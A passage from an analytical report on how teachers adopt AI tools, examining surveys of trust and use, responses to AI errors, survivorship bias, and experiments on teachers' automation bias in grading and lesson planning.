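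This means that the survey provides much weaker support for the path from usefulness to intention than the original coefficient suggests. It does not prove that job relevance is the real cause. To measure job relevance, teachers were asked, among other things, whether using AI is important in their lesson planning, and those who already plan to keep using AI are likely to say yes.

The samples are also a problem. Sun and colleagues recruited teachers through the messaging app WeChat and relied on participants to pass the survey on. Teachers who had given up on AI after a bad experience may have been less likely to receive it or to answer. Trainees can say what they intend to do when they become teachers, but most have little experience of preparing a full day's lessons the night before. Guohua and Jingfang note that trainees lack the workplace pressures of professional teachers. This could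 make them more or less patient with a tool that needs checking.

These surveys rely on teachers' own reports, usually collected at a single point in time. The intention scale can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues included the statement that the teacher will continue to acquire information about AI-assisted lesson planning, and someone who had just found a serious error might agree with that more strongly than before. Stated intention is also weaker evidence than either self-reported use, which Davis's original studies relied on, or use measured directly, as in Szajna's (1996) *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*.

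It is also uncertain whether trust affects perceived usefulness or the reverse. Iqbal and Naeem Khan (2026), in *Navigating the New Normal*, surveyed 550 university staff and found that those with more trust in generative AI expected it to perform better. They interpret this as an effect of trust on expected performance, which is close to perceived usefulness. Mosia and colleagues and *From Perception to Practice* instead treat usefulness as influencing trust. Both directions are plausible. A teacher who distrusts a chatbot has to check its output more, so it saves her less time, while a teacher who has saved a lot of time may come to trust it.

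A one-off survey can't easily show whether trust affects perceived usefulness or the reverse. If the two correlate at 0.40, the standardised coefficient is 0.40 whether trust alone is used to predict usefulness or usefulness alone is used to predict trust. Mosia and colleagues compared two longer models and found that the one with usefulness before trust fitted their data better. But a better fit doesn't show which belief came first, and the impossible scores affect this comparison too.

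Even if trust affects perceived usefulness, the coefficients don't show how either changes when a teacher finds an error. They mostly come from comparing teachers who trust AI with teachers who don't, and these groups may also differ in training, subject, workload and enthusiasm for technology. The effect of an error may depend on how much the teacher already checks. After finding a wrong date, a teacher who had never checked anything might start spending 25 minutes on every plan and find the tool much less useful. The same error might lower the trust of a teacher who already checked everything without adding to her work.

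The experiment with two versions of the railway lesson plan would measure the total effect of an error on trust, perceived usefulness and intention, but not how much of that effect came from the time spent checking. To find out, researchers could also randomly vary checking time by giving half of the teachers in each group a plan that links every date to a reliable source, and the other half the same plan without links. If an error reduced perceived usefulness much less in plans with links, checking time would explain a good part of the loss.

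This design needs more teachers because the researchers would be comparing two effects rather than two averages. In the simpler experiment, they would need about 128 teachers in total to detect a fall of half a standard deviation. To detect a difference of that size between the two effects just as reliably, they would need about 500.

The results could also help schools and developers decide what to change. Venkatesh and Bala (2008), in *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions*, report that critics often fault the original model for its lack of practical guidance. A developer who knows only that teachers intend to use tools they find useful cannot tell whether to spend money on reducing errors or on making checking quicker.

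Researchers should also ask teachers how many minutes they expect to save on the next plan, because their agreement with a statement about productivity is hard to compare with the time they spend checking. Researchers could use the answers to test the earlier calculation. If a full check takes 25 minutes, one error should reduce the expected saving by about 24 minutes, from 28 to 4. If links cut the check to 5 minutes without making it less thorough, one error should reduce the saving by only about 9 minutes, from 33 to 24.

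## Whether teachers stop using tools that make mistakes

Many teachers who think AI tools are inaccurate still use them. In the United States, teachers' use of AI rose steeply until 2025 and has since levelled off. But most surveys only count how many teachers use AI, so they can't show whether a teacher who found an error gave up the tool or made a smaller change instead.

### Use between 2023 and 2026

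The EdWeek Research Center, which surveys US educators, recorded the steepest rise in teachers' use of AI. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that about a third of teachers used AI at least a little in 2023 and 2024, and 61% did in 2025. Langreo's later article, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026), reports that use has held steady over the past year.

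The research organisation RAND also found rapid growth in teachers' use of AI. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, cites RAND's autumn 2023 survey, in which nearly one in five teachers used AI for teaching. By 2025, 53% of core-subject teachers did, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). In Gallup's spring 2025 survey of 2,232 public school teachers, 32% used AI at least weekly and 28% used it less often.

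| Survey of US teachers | Earlier waves | Later waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EdWeek Research Center | 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 | 61% in 2025, then steady |
| RAND | Nearly 20% in autumn 2023 | 53% in 2025 (core subjects only) |
| Gallup | 60% in spring 2025 | 59% (published October 2026) |

The rise doesn't show that errors are harmless, because they could have put off some teachers while other changes brought in many more. The share of teachers with any AI training grew from 29% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, companies such as Google and Canva built AI into software that teachers already had, and the models became more accurate.

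The plateau is a little more informative. Models kept improving in 2026 but use stayed flat, so inaccuracy is probably not the main thing limiting use. This is weak evidence, because some school products run on older models and a teacher who gave up on AI tools in 2024 may not know they have improved.

The number of users can also stay nearly the same while many teachers quit and others start. If 60 of 100 teachers use AI one year, and 10 of them quit while 9 others start, the total the next year is 59. It would also be 59 if one teacher quit and nobody started. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same teachers from year to year.

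### Where accuracy ranks among the reasons for not using AI

Concern about accuracy is the most common reason teachers give for not using AI in one large survey, but it barely appears in several others. Among teachers in England who did not use AI, Wespieser found that 56% cited concerns about reliability, ahead of cheating and pupils' overreliance on AI (46% each). 35% believed that AI would not save time because they would have to check its output, and only 19% lacked confidence in learning to use it.

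In TALIS 2024, the OECD's international survey of teachers, the most common reason for not using AI was a lack of knowledge and skills. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 75% of non-users gave this reason, 48% believed teachers should not use AI in teaching, and 12% said their school did not allow it. The OECD adds that 37% said their school lacked the infrastructure.

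| Survey | Most common reason for non-use | Place of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher Tapp, England, late 2025 | Concerns about reliability (56%) | First |
| TALIS, lower secondary teachers, 2024 | Lack of knowledge and skills (75%) | Not among the reasons listed above |
| University of Illinois, one US state | AI should not be used in education (44%) | Not among the main reasons |
| EdWeek Research Center, late 2023 | Other priorities (46%) | Not in the top five |

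The EdWeek figures come from *Most Teachers Are Not Using AI. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2024), which covers 498 teachers. One of them, a health teacher in Nevada, wrote that staff spent all day trying to stop the children from fighting. In the University of Illinois survey, other non-users lacked the skills or felt overwhelmed by new technology.

These rankings depend partly on the options each survey offered. If "reliability" isn't on the list, a teacher who thinks AI gets too much wrong may tick "AI should not be used in education" instead, and the results won't show that her concern was accuracy. The surveys also took place in different countries and years, so they don't show that teachers in England care more about accuracy than teachers elsewhere do.

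Even in England, the worry about reliability is mostly not a reaction to errors that teachers found themselves. Wespieser reports that 12% of teachers have never used AI for schoolwork. If these are the non-users who gave their reasons, about 7% of all teachers avoid AI at least partly because of reliability, and none of them has found an error by using it for schoolwork. They may have read about errors or heard about them from colleagues.

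Teachers who use AI worry about its accuracy too. In TALIS, 66% of teachers believed that AI makes inappropriate or incorrect recommendations, and 41% used it. Even if every non-user held that belief, about one in six users (7% of all teachers) must have held it too, and the true share is probably much higher. Ler reports in *Teacher Optimism on AI Is Dropping. The Reason Isn’t the Technology* that inaccuracy, generic output and cheating were among the main concerns of teachers whom Stanford researchers brought together to discuss AI tools.

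*What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI?* (Prothero, 2026) reports on a panel of experts who mainly blamed a lack of training and teachers' own hesitancy. This fits the TALIS results, though hesitancy could easily include doubts about accuracy.

### Using a tool despite doubting it

If doubts about accuracy reduced use, frequent users should think AI is more accurate than occasional users do. Bui, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *Exploring pre-service teachers’ generative AI readiness and behavioral intentions*, a small Finnish pilot run between April and June 2024. Of the 77 trainee teachers who answered, 21 had never used generative AI. The other 56, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT, rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 6. Of these, 23 used it frequently or daily and 33 used it rarely or occasionally.

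| | Occasional users | Frequent users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived accuracy | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| Perceived usefulness | 3.91 | 4.82 |
| Intention to use generative AI | 3.56 | 4.60 |

Both groups thought AI was fairly inaccurate, with no statistically significant difference between them (*p* = 0.74), but frequent users found it much more useful. Bui and colleagues suggest that efficiency, ease of use and help with ideas outweigh concerns about accuracy. That may be right, but the survey can't show why frequent users kept using ChatGPT. They may have found it useful because they had practised with it.

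The accuracy result is also uncertain. With groups this small, the true averages could differ by almost half a point in either direction. The accuracy scale combined beliefs about the output with the intention to check it, so a careful trainee who thought ChatGPT was usually right could have got a low score. The scale's internal consistency was also only moderate (Cronbach's alpha of 0.61).

How the trainees used AI probably matters more. Of the 71 uses they mentioned, 30 involved coming up with ideas, including meals and grocery lists, and only 17 concerned teaching. A false statement does little harm in a list of warm-up activities, because the trainee can pick another activity. A practising teacher who uses ChatGPT for answer keys might be less tolerant of errors. The models have also improved a great deal since spring 2024, so the pilot is mainly useful as a record of how trainees coped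 with weaker ones.

Michigan teachers' use of AI also grew without a lasting rise in trust. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2026) reports three annual surveys in which educators rated their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100. Teachers' average rose from 43.7 in 2024 to 53.6 in 2025, then fell back to 43.7 in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of teachers who reported using AI in their classrooms more than doubled, which suggests that trust alone does not determine use.

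But only 136 educators answered in 2026, about 64 of them teachers, and they were not a random sample. A third of respondents belonged to an association for computer users in education, up from 13% in the two earlier surveys. This change in membership could explain some of the rise in use, though it makes the fall in trust more surprising. The survey does not establish why trust fell, and respondents' most common worries were about training, time and students' learning.

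US teachers also use AI while disliking its effect on schools. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a nationally representative poll of 545 teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI for their work, but only 9% thought its impact on education was positive and 40% negative. Many objected to its effects on students, such as making it harder for them to learn critical thinking, but that objection need not stop a teacher from using a chatbot to write a letter to parents.

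### Five responses to an error

The history teacher who found the wrong railway date has at least five options, and quitting the tool is only one of them. A survey question about whether she uses AI would record four of these options in the same way.

| Response | What she does | "Do you use AI?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quitting | Goes back to writing every plan herself | No |
| Switching tools | Moves to a different chatbot | Yes |
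| Limiting the tool to low-stakes tasks | Keeps it for warm-up activities and staffroom quizzes | Yes |
| Checking more | Looks up every date in the next plan | Yes |
| Carrying on unchanged | Corrects the date and plans the next lesson as before | Yes |

Some surveys don't distinguish teachers who quit using AI from those who still use it. Ipsos asked whether teachers had used AI for their work, so a teacher who tried it once and quit would also say yes.

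The best indication of how many teachers quit early comes from a poll of 11,500 educators worldwide by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. About a fifth of the respondents were administrators or support staff. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports that 58% used AI regularly or occasionally, 22% had tried it once or twice, and about 20% had never used it. So more than a quarter of those who had tried AI had used it only once or twice. Some of them had probably only just started, and others may have lacked time or found the output dull, so the share who quit because of an error must be smaller.

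An Ipsos poll gives a lower figure. In it, 37% of teachers said they had never used AI for work, and 44% said they did not use it for planning or administration in an average week. At least 7% of teachers, or about one in nine of those who had used AI for work, had therefore tried it but did not use it weekly for those tasks. Some of them may use it once a month or only during lessons.

The same poll gives a reason to doubt that many teachers quit because checking took too long. It asked about productivity in a question open to anyone who had ever used AI, including former users. Only 2% said AI made them less productive, while 69% said more productive and 29% saw no effect. But a teacher who tried a chatbot twice and then dropped it might well have chosen "no impact", and 14% said AI saved them no time.

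There is much less evidence on switching. Wespieser found that teachers mostly rely on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that the few who use tools made for schools strongly recommend them. These findings don't show whether teachers left another tool because it made mistakes. Switching could be sensible, because models differ widely in how often they guess. But a teacher who moves to a chatbot with the same weaknesses and hasn't yet seen it fail may trust it too much.

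Teachers use AI less for grading than for preparation. Among the Ipsos users, 69% had created classroom materials with AI and 52% had planned lessons, but only 15% had graded work or given written feedback. In TALIS, 26% of users had assessed or marked work with AI. Wespieser's 46% for marking is much higher, perhaps because the question was worded differently or because English teachers count different tasks as marking. Low use for grading doesn't prove that teachers restricted their use of AI after an error, because many may never have tried grading with it.

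The Finnish trainees described in their own words how they handled problems with AI output. Of their 76 comments, 38 described editing the output, 16 checking or critically evaluating it, 8 keeping AI for particular tasks, 6 rewriting the prompt and 8 future plans. All of these trainees had used AI, and any who had quit had little reason to describe how they edited its output. The comments covered irrelevant or badly worded output as well as false statements.

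Some teachers keep using a tool exactly as before after it makes a mistake. This response is the hardest to see because the teacher does nothing new. It may be reasonable if she already checked everything or had expected an occasional wrong date, but it is risky if she had expected the tool to be right and still doesn't check the next lesson plan. A usage log would look the same in both cases.

### Editing AI lesson plans in India

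*Shiksha Copilot* describes a lesson-planning tool that produced weaker material in one language than in another. Government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka used the tool from December 2024 to March 2025, and the study covers 1,043 teachers. A language model drafted plans based on the state's textbooks, and 23 curators helped review the drafts. Teachers then adapted the plans for their own classes, in English or Kannada, the main local language.

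The English plans were highly reliable, while the Kannada translations needed extensive language edits. In both languages, teachers drew on their own knowledge and colleagues' help to fill gaps and adapt the plans to their classes. In this case, teachers repaired the faulty output and the tool remained useful. They spent less time on planning and reported less stress.

Several features of the project made correcting the plans more attractive than giving up the tool. Curators had reviewed the drafts before teachers saw them, and mentors trained the teachers and supported them throughout. Schools also needed written lesson plans, in a format set by the state, as proof of preparation, so even a plan with clumsy Kannada could save a teacher a lot of paperwork. A teacher in England who uses ChatGPT alone has no curator or mentor, and may have less paperwork to avoid.

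The faults in Kannada were mainly linguistic, and a native speaker can spot an awkward sentence much more easily than a wrong date. Four months is also a short time, and teachers may put up with more editing in a new project than in its third year. The paper cites a less encouraging case from Sierra Leone, where Choi and colleagues found that an AI chatbot made teachers more confident, but that limited infrastructure and gaps in trust made it harder to sustain use.

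### What usage logs could show

Researchers could use usage logs to check directly whether teachers stop using a tool after an error. They would have to identify when a teacher noticed a mistake, for example because she told the chatbot that a date was wrong, and then see whether she came back. *Shiksha Copilot* and the Colleague AI pilot both collected logs, but a log records a teacher's reaction to an error only if she reacts inside the tool, not if she corrects the date in her own document.

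The researcher would also need a comparison group, because people stop using new software for many reasons. Suppose 30% of teachers would stop using a chatbot in a given month even without finding an error. If 35% stop in the month after finding one, the error accounts for about 5 percentage points of that.

A simple comparison of teachers who found an error with those who never did could make errors appear to increase adoption. If 1% of statements are wrong and a teacher notices half of the errors, as in the earlier calculation, her chance of having noticed at least one error is 18% after one plan and 99% after 25. So teachers who have noticed an error tend to be those who have used the tool longest. A fair comparison has to match each teacher who finds an error in, say, her fifth plan with others who have also made five plans and haven't found one yet.

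### The teachers missing from studies of users

Studies of current users leave out teachers who stopped using the tool. This survivorship bias makes errors seem less damaging than they are.

Suppose 100 teachers start using a chatbot, and all rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. In the first month, 40 notice an error. Half of these barely mind, so their trust falls to 3.8 and they keep using it. The other half feel misled, so their trust falls to 2 and they quit. Of the 60 who notice no error, 6 quit for other reasons, and the other 54 keep using it and still rate their trust at 4.

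| | Everyone who started | Users who remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of teachers | 100 | 74 |
| Share who noticed an error | 40% | 27% |
| Average fall in trust after an error | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Share who quit after an error | 50% | Unknown |

A researcher who surveyed only the remaining 74 teachers would conclude that an error lowers trust by 0.2 points, less than a fifth of the true average, and would underestimate how common errors are. Her respondents might all truthfully say that they found a mistake and kept using the tool.

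The Finnish pilot partly has this weakness. Trainees who had never used AI skipped the questions about accuracy, so the pilot can't show whether doubts about accuracy had kept them from using it. Those who had tried ChatGPT and stopped may have called themselves rare users, or may not have answered a voluntary survey about AI.

Surveys of non-users don't necessarily identify teachers who have stopped using AI. TALIS counts teachers as non-users if they have not used AI in their teaching in the past 12 months, so someone who quit two years ago is in the same group as someone who never tried it. In its 2023 figures, the EdWeek survey divided teachers who had not used AI by whether they planned to start, which leaves no obvious category for someone who had started and stopped. A simple improvement would be to ask teachers whether they had stopped using a tool in the past year, and why.

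### When schools stop using a tool

Schools and ministries also adopt tools, and their decisions can override a teacher's own. In the Ipsos poll, 44% of teachers said their school provided AI software for them, and 39% said it encouraged them to use AI in the classroom, while 7% said it discouraged them. The history teacher stops using a tool she trusts if her school cancels the subscription, and if the school renews, she may keep using a tool she would have dropped.

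Vanderbilt University in the United States disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, partly because it expected the tool to make errors. The detector estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's text, and Turnitin said that it wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so it calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university also objected that Turnitin had not explained in detail how the detector worked.

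This case resembles grading more than lesson planning, because the errors would have hurt students most. A detector also differs from the tools teachers plan with, since it classifies text rather than writing it. Many teachers would choose differently from Vanderbilt. In the Ipsos poll, 64% of teachers wanted their school or district to provide a free AI detector, although only 36% called detectors reliable and 4% called them very reliable.

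South Korea is a less clear case. In August 2025, months after schools started using AI digital textbooks, its National Assembly removed their official textbook status and left them as optional supplementary material. Critics had complained about inaccuracies, but also about privacy, screen time and extra work for teachers, and the government had changed since the textbooks were introduced. The textbooks might therefore have lost their status even if they had made no mistakes.

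Institutions can also restrict a tool without withdrawing it, as a teacher might by using a chatbot only for warm-up activities. Oak National Academy, which provides publicly funded lesson materials in England, launched its AI lesson assistant Aila in 2024 on a separate "labs" website to show that it was experimental. Its chief executive, John Roberts, recalls in *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026) that schools were wary of the uneven quality and reliability of early tools. Oak applied the label before teachers had encountered Aila's mistakes, so teachers had less reason to feel misled when they found one.

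## Why teachers let wrong AI outputs stand

Teachers who keep using an AI tool sometimes let its mistakes stand, even when they have the information to correct them. In an experiment in Greece, teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it than when they thought a colleague had. This doesn't contradict the evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, because the two reactions tend to occur in different situations.

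### Wrong advice followed and problems missed

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). The history teacher makes an error of omission if she asks the chatbot to list the mistakes in a student's essay, it overlooks a wrong date, and she misses the date too, though she would have caught it on her own. Both errors are forms of misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley linked in 1997 to poor monitoring and biased decisions.

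Skitka's group tested both in a simple flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among students who worked without it. It also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92.

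Blind faith in the aid can't easily explain this, because the students underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Over the whole session, they responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid, compared with 84 without it. A teacher might likewise make fewer mistakes overall with an AI tool, but make some that she would not have made alone.

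Medical studies also show that computer advice can both correct and cause errors. In a thesis on computer advice for doctors, Goddard describes a 1999 study in which diagnostic software led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop a correct diagnosis of their own in 6%. Goddard also led a 2011 review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. According to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (*Automation bias*, 2026), the review found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, for example from 20% to about 25%. Workload, task complexity and time pressure, all familiar to teachers, contributed to automation bias.

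Experts can also be misled by wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the system look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

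However, some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. A teacher marking her own class may therefore be more vigilant than an online worker, though the radiologists' results show that experts are not always vigilant.

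Teachers may also check less as tools improve. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians become less able to detect the failures that remain. Whether more errors get through depends on how much checking declines. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its statements wrong and a teacher catches 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 statements, 50 are wrong and 5 of those errors reach the class. If a new model gets 1% wrong, there are 10 errors, and more than 5 reach the class only if the teacher catches fewer than half of them.

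The same paper describes people who followed wrong advice even though they had opened the information that showed it was wrong, because they did not take it in. A teacher could make the same mistake with a textbook open beside an AI answer key, so the time she spends checking is an imperfect measure of how well she checks.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 working teachers across Greece would correct a wrong mark. Each teacher reviewed one piece of student work with five answers in their own subject. The work came with a checklist stating whether each answer was right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

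The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the suggested mark and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others read that an AI grading system had. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was three points too high. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers.

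After reading the work, each teacher entered the mark that they thought it deserved. The main outcome was the grading fairness gap, the distance between that mark and the fair one:

Gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

For example, suppose a teacher sees the work with four right answers and raises the 5 to a 6. Her gap is |6 − 8| = 2, because she corrected one point of a three-point error. The gap would have been 3 if she had kept the 5 and zero if she had given an 8. The formula ignores direction, so a 10 would also give a gap of 2.

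| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With a harsh mark, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap for a colleague's mark. This headline estimate adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both estimates are reasonable, because the labels were random and 0.20 lies well inside the interval around 0.30.

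Different kinds of behaviour could also produce the same average. Nearly every teacher may have stayed slightly closer to the AI's mark than to a colleague's, or an extra 10% of teachers may have kept the 5 when they would otherwise have given an 8, since 10% of three points is also 0.30. The second would be worse for the students affected, who would each lose three points.

The label explains only part of the error that remained. Even when teachers thought that a colleague had given the harsh mark, the average gap was 46% of the original three-point error, compared with 53% for the AI. Part of this gap may be legitimate disagreement, because a teacher might think that one wrong answer should cost more than two points. Seeing a suggested mark of 5 may also have drawn teachers' own marks towards it, whoever had supposedly given it.

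The experiment can't separate these causes, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. The same team registered a follow-up that would help. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers, give some of them no suggestion, and include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

The AI label made no statistically significant difference when the mark was lenient. This result is much less precise than the one for harsh marks, and its interval includes an increase of 0.30. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed them together. However, the public part of the study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), does not mention harsh and lenient versions,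 so it is unclear whether they planned this comparison in advance. Other researchers should repeat it before schools rely on teachers to catch lenient AI marks.

The registration also lists a different main outcome, the distance between the teacher's mark and the suggested one. The change of outcome matters little for the harsh marks, where the suggestion is 5 and the fair mark is 8. A teacher who gives a 6 is one point from the suggestion and two from the fair mark. For any mark between 5 and 8 the two distances add up to three, so each can be calculated from the other.

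The teachers may have noticed the AI's errors, although the paper's title asks why experts miss them. With a checklist in front of them, many probably saw that 5 was too low but chose to raise it only part of the way. The published outcome does not distinguish teachers who thought the mark was right from those who hesitated to overrule it. A school would need to respond differently to each problem, because teachers who hesitate already have the information that the others lack.

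### Which teachers deferred most

When marks were harsh, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their skills lower.

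Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing groups, because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The university's own account, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is bolder. In it, Megalokonomou says that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors".

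That also goes beyond the results because each subgroup figure compares how teachers treated an AI's mark with how similar teachers treated a colleague's, not how well each group corrected AI marks. Suppose younger teachers left an average gap of 1.0 for a colleague's mark and 1.46 for an AI's, while older teachers left 1.6 for both. The AI label would affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct AI marks more fully than older teachers did.

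### Did the AI seem more competent?

After entering a mark, the teachers rated the original grader on intent, ability, comprehension, responsibility and fairness. Goulas and colleagues conclude from these ratings that teachers left more of a strict AI's mark in place because the AI seemed competent and accountable. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%.

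These shares add up to 120% because the researchers estimated them separately and the ratings overlap. A teacher who considers a grader capable will often consider it responsible too, so the two shares can't be independent parts of the explanation.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes the ability ratings in two incompatible ways. An effect that runs through perceived ability is the product of two links:

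Effect through ability = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and *b* is how much the gap widens for each extra point of rated ability. The paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, so *a* is negative. Since the estimated product of *a* and *b* is positive (0.218), *b* must be negative too, meaning that teachers who thought the grader was more able corrected its harsh mark more fully. If teachers had deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able, both *a* and *b* should have been positive.

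Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might turn *a* positive, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It reports that teachers rated the human as more able than the AI by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh, and it suggests that they take strictness as a sign of competence. This may hold when teachers compare a strict AI with a lenient one, but it doesn't explain why they would defer to a strict AI more than to a strict colleague whom they consider more able.

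Goulas and colleagues asked for the ratings after the grading decision so that the questions would not influence the mark. This protected the main result, but it also made the ratings weaker evidence of why teachers let marks stand. A teacher who has just kept a 5 may rate the grader as capable to justify the decision. The researchers call the evidence on causes suggestive.

Two other explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them. A teacher who sees an unexpectedly low mark may wonder whether the grader noticed a fault she missed, and she may think a machine is more likely than a colleague to notice one. A generous mark would not raise this worry. Or she may feel more comfortable overruling a colleague's harsh mark because she has done it before.

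The study also left out much of what makes real grading difficult or important. Each teacher judged one invented exercise in an online survey with a median length of about seven minutes. No student received the mark, and the teachers had no earlier AI mistakes to learn from. In a real class, a teacher would rarely have a checklist that gave away the answer, so she might defer to the AI more because she was less certain. She might also defer less because she knew the student and would have to explain the grade to a parent.

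In the survey at the end, these teachers had reservations about AI. Although 48% used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, 26% had never tried it, and only 16% actively encouraged other teachers to use it. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. Three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned ethical matters, such as AI's failure to consider a student's circumstances. One teacher asked whether AI could take into account that a student had missed lessons through illness.

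Megalokonomou sees a contradiction here. She told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". The averages show that a generally sceptical group deferred to a harsh AI mark, but not that the most sceptical teachers deferred as much as the rest. The survey also came after the experiment, so having just seen a bad AI mark may have lowered some of the ratings.

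### A classroom trial in Turkey

The Greek experiment measured what teachers did with one mark, while a trial in Turkey instead measured what happened to students. In that trial, described in the draft paper *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers at a chain of middle and high schools an AI assistant. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for 10 weeks in spring 2025, according to *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). The assistant used ChatGPT technology and fitted Turkey's national curriculum. Teachers mainly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

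Students whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their average motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would move a median student to about the 46th percentile. Average achievement did not change. But Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183 among students of lower-performing teachers, whom the researchers identified by their students' earlier marks. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm. External exams measured achievement, so teachers' grading standards can't explain the fall in achievement.

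The conversation logs suggest that teachers did little to improve the output. About two-thirds of the conversations were about producing teaching materials, and the median conversation contained only two teacher prompts. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it as is. However, the logs don't show whether a teacher rewrote a worksheet after copying it into her own document.

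Sungu and colleagues did not analyse the AI-generated materials or observe lessons, so the trial does not show that factual errors caused any of the harm. The materials could have been accurate but dull. Sungu suggests that teachers lose their personal voice when they use AI-generated text. Weaker teachers may also have learned less about a topic because they no longer prepared the lesson themselves. If errors were the main cause, one might expect a clearer effect on exam results than on enjoyment, but the average effect was clearer on enjoyment.

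A comment on Kirschner's post describes the kind of error that the trial could not count. A teacher recalls a colleague who generated worksheets and never checked the facts in them. The teacher also says that an AI tool once cited an episode of a series that did not exist, and that a student came for help because she couldn't find it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an uncaught error can waste a student's time without the person who set the work ever hearing about it.

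Teachers in the trial's control group could use any other AI tool, so the results concern access to this particular assistant rather than AI against no AI. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Better models would probably reduce any harm from false statements, but they might not help if the problem is that teachers think less about their lessons.

### Effort, attitudes and early errors

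*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026), a larger experiment with other participants, shows more directly who lets wrong AI suggestions through. In it, 2,784 US adults recruited online checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. On each of ten screens, they saw a table from a company report and a number that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and decided whether the number was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

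The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, four of which were wrong, were the same for everyone. The researchers also varied whether participants had to enter the right number when they rejected a suggestion, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus.

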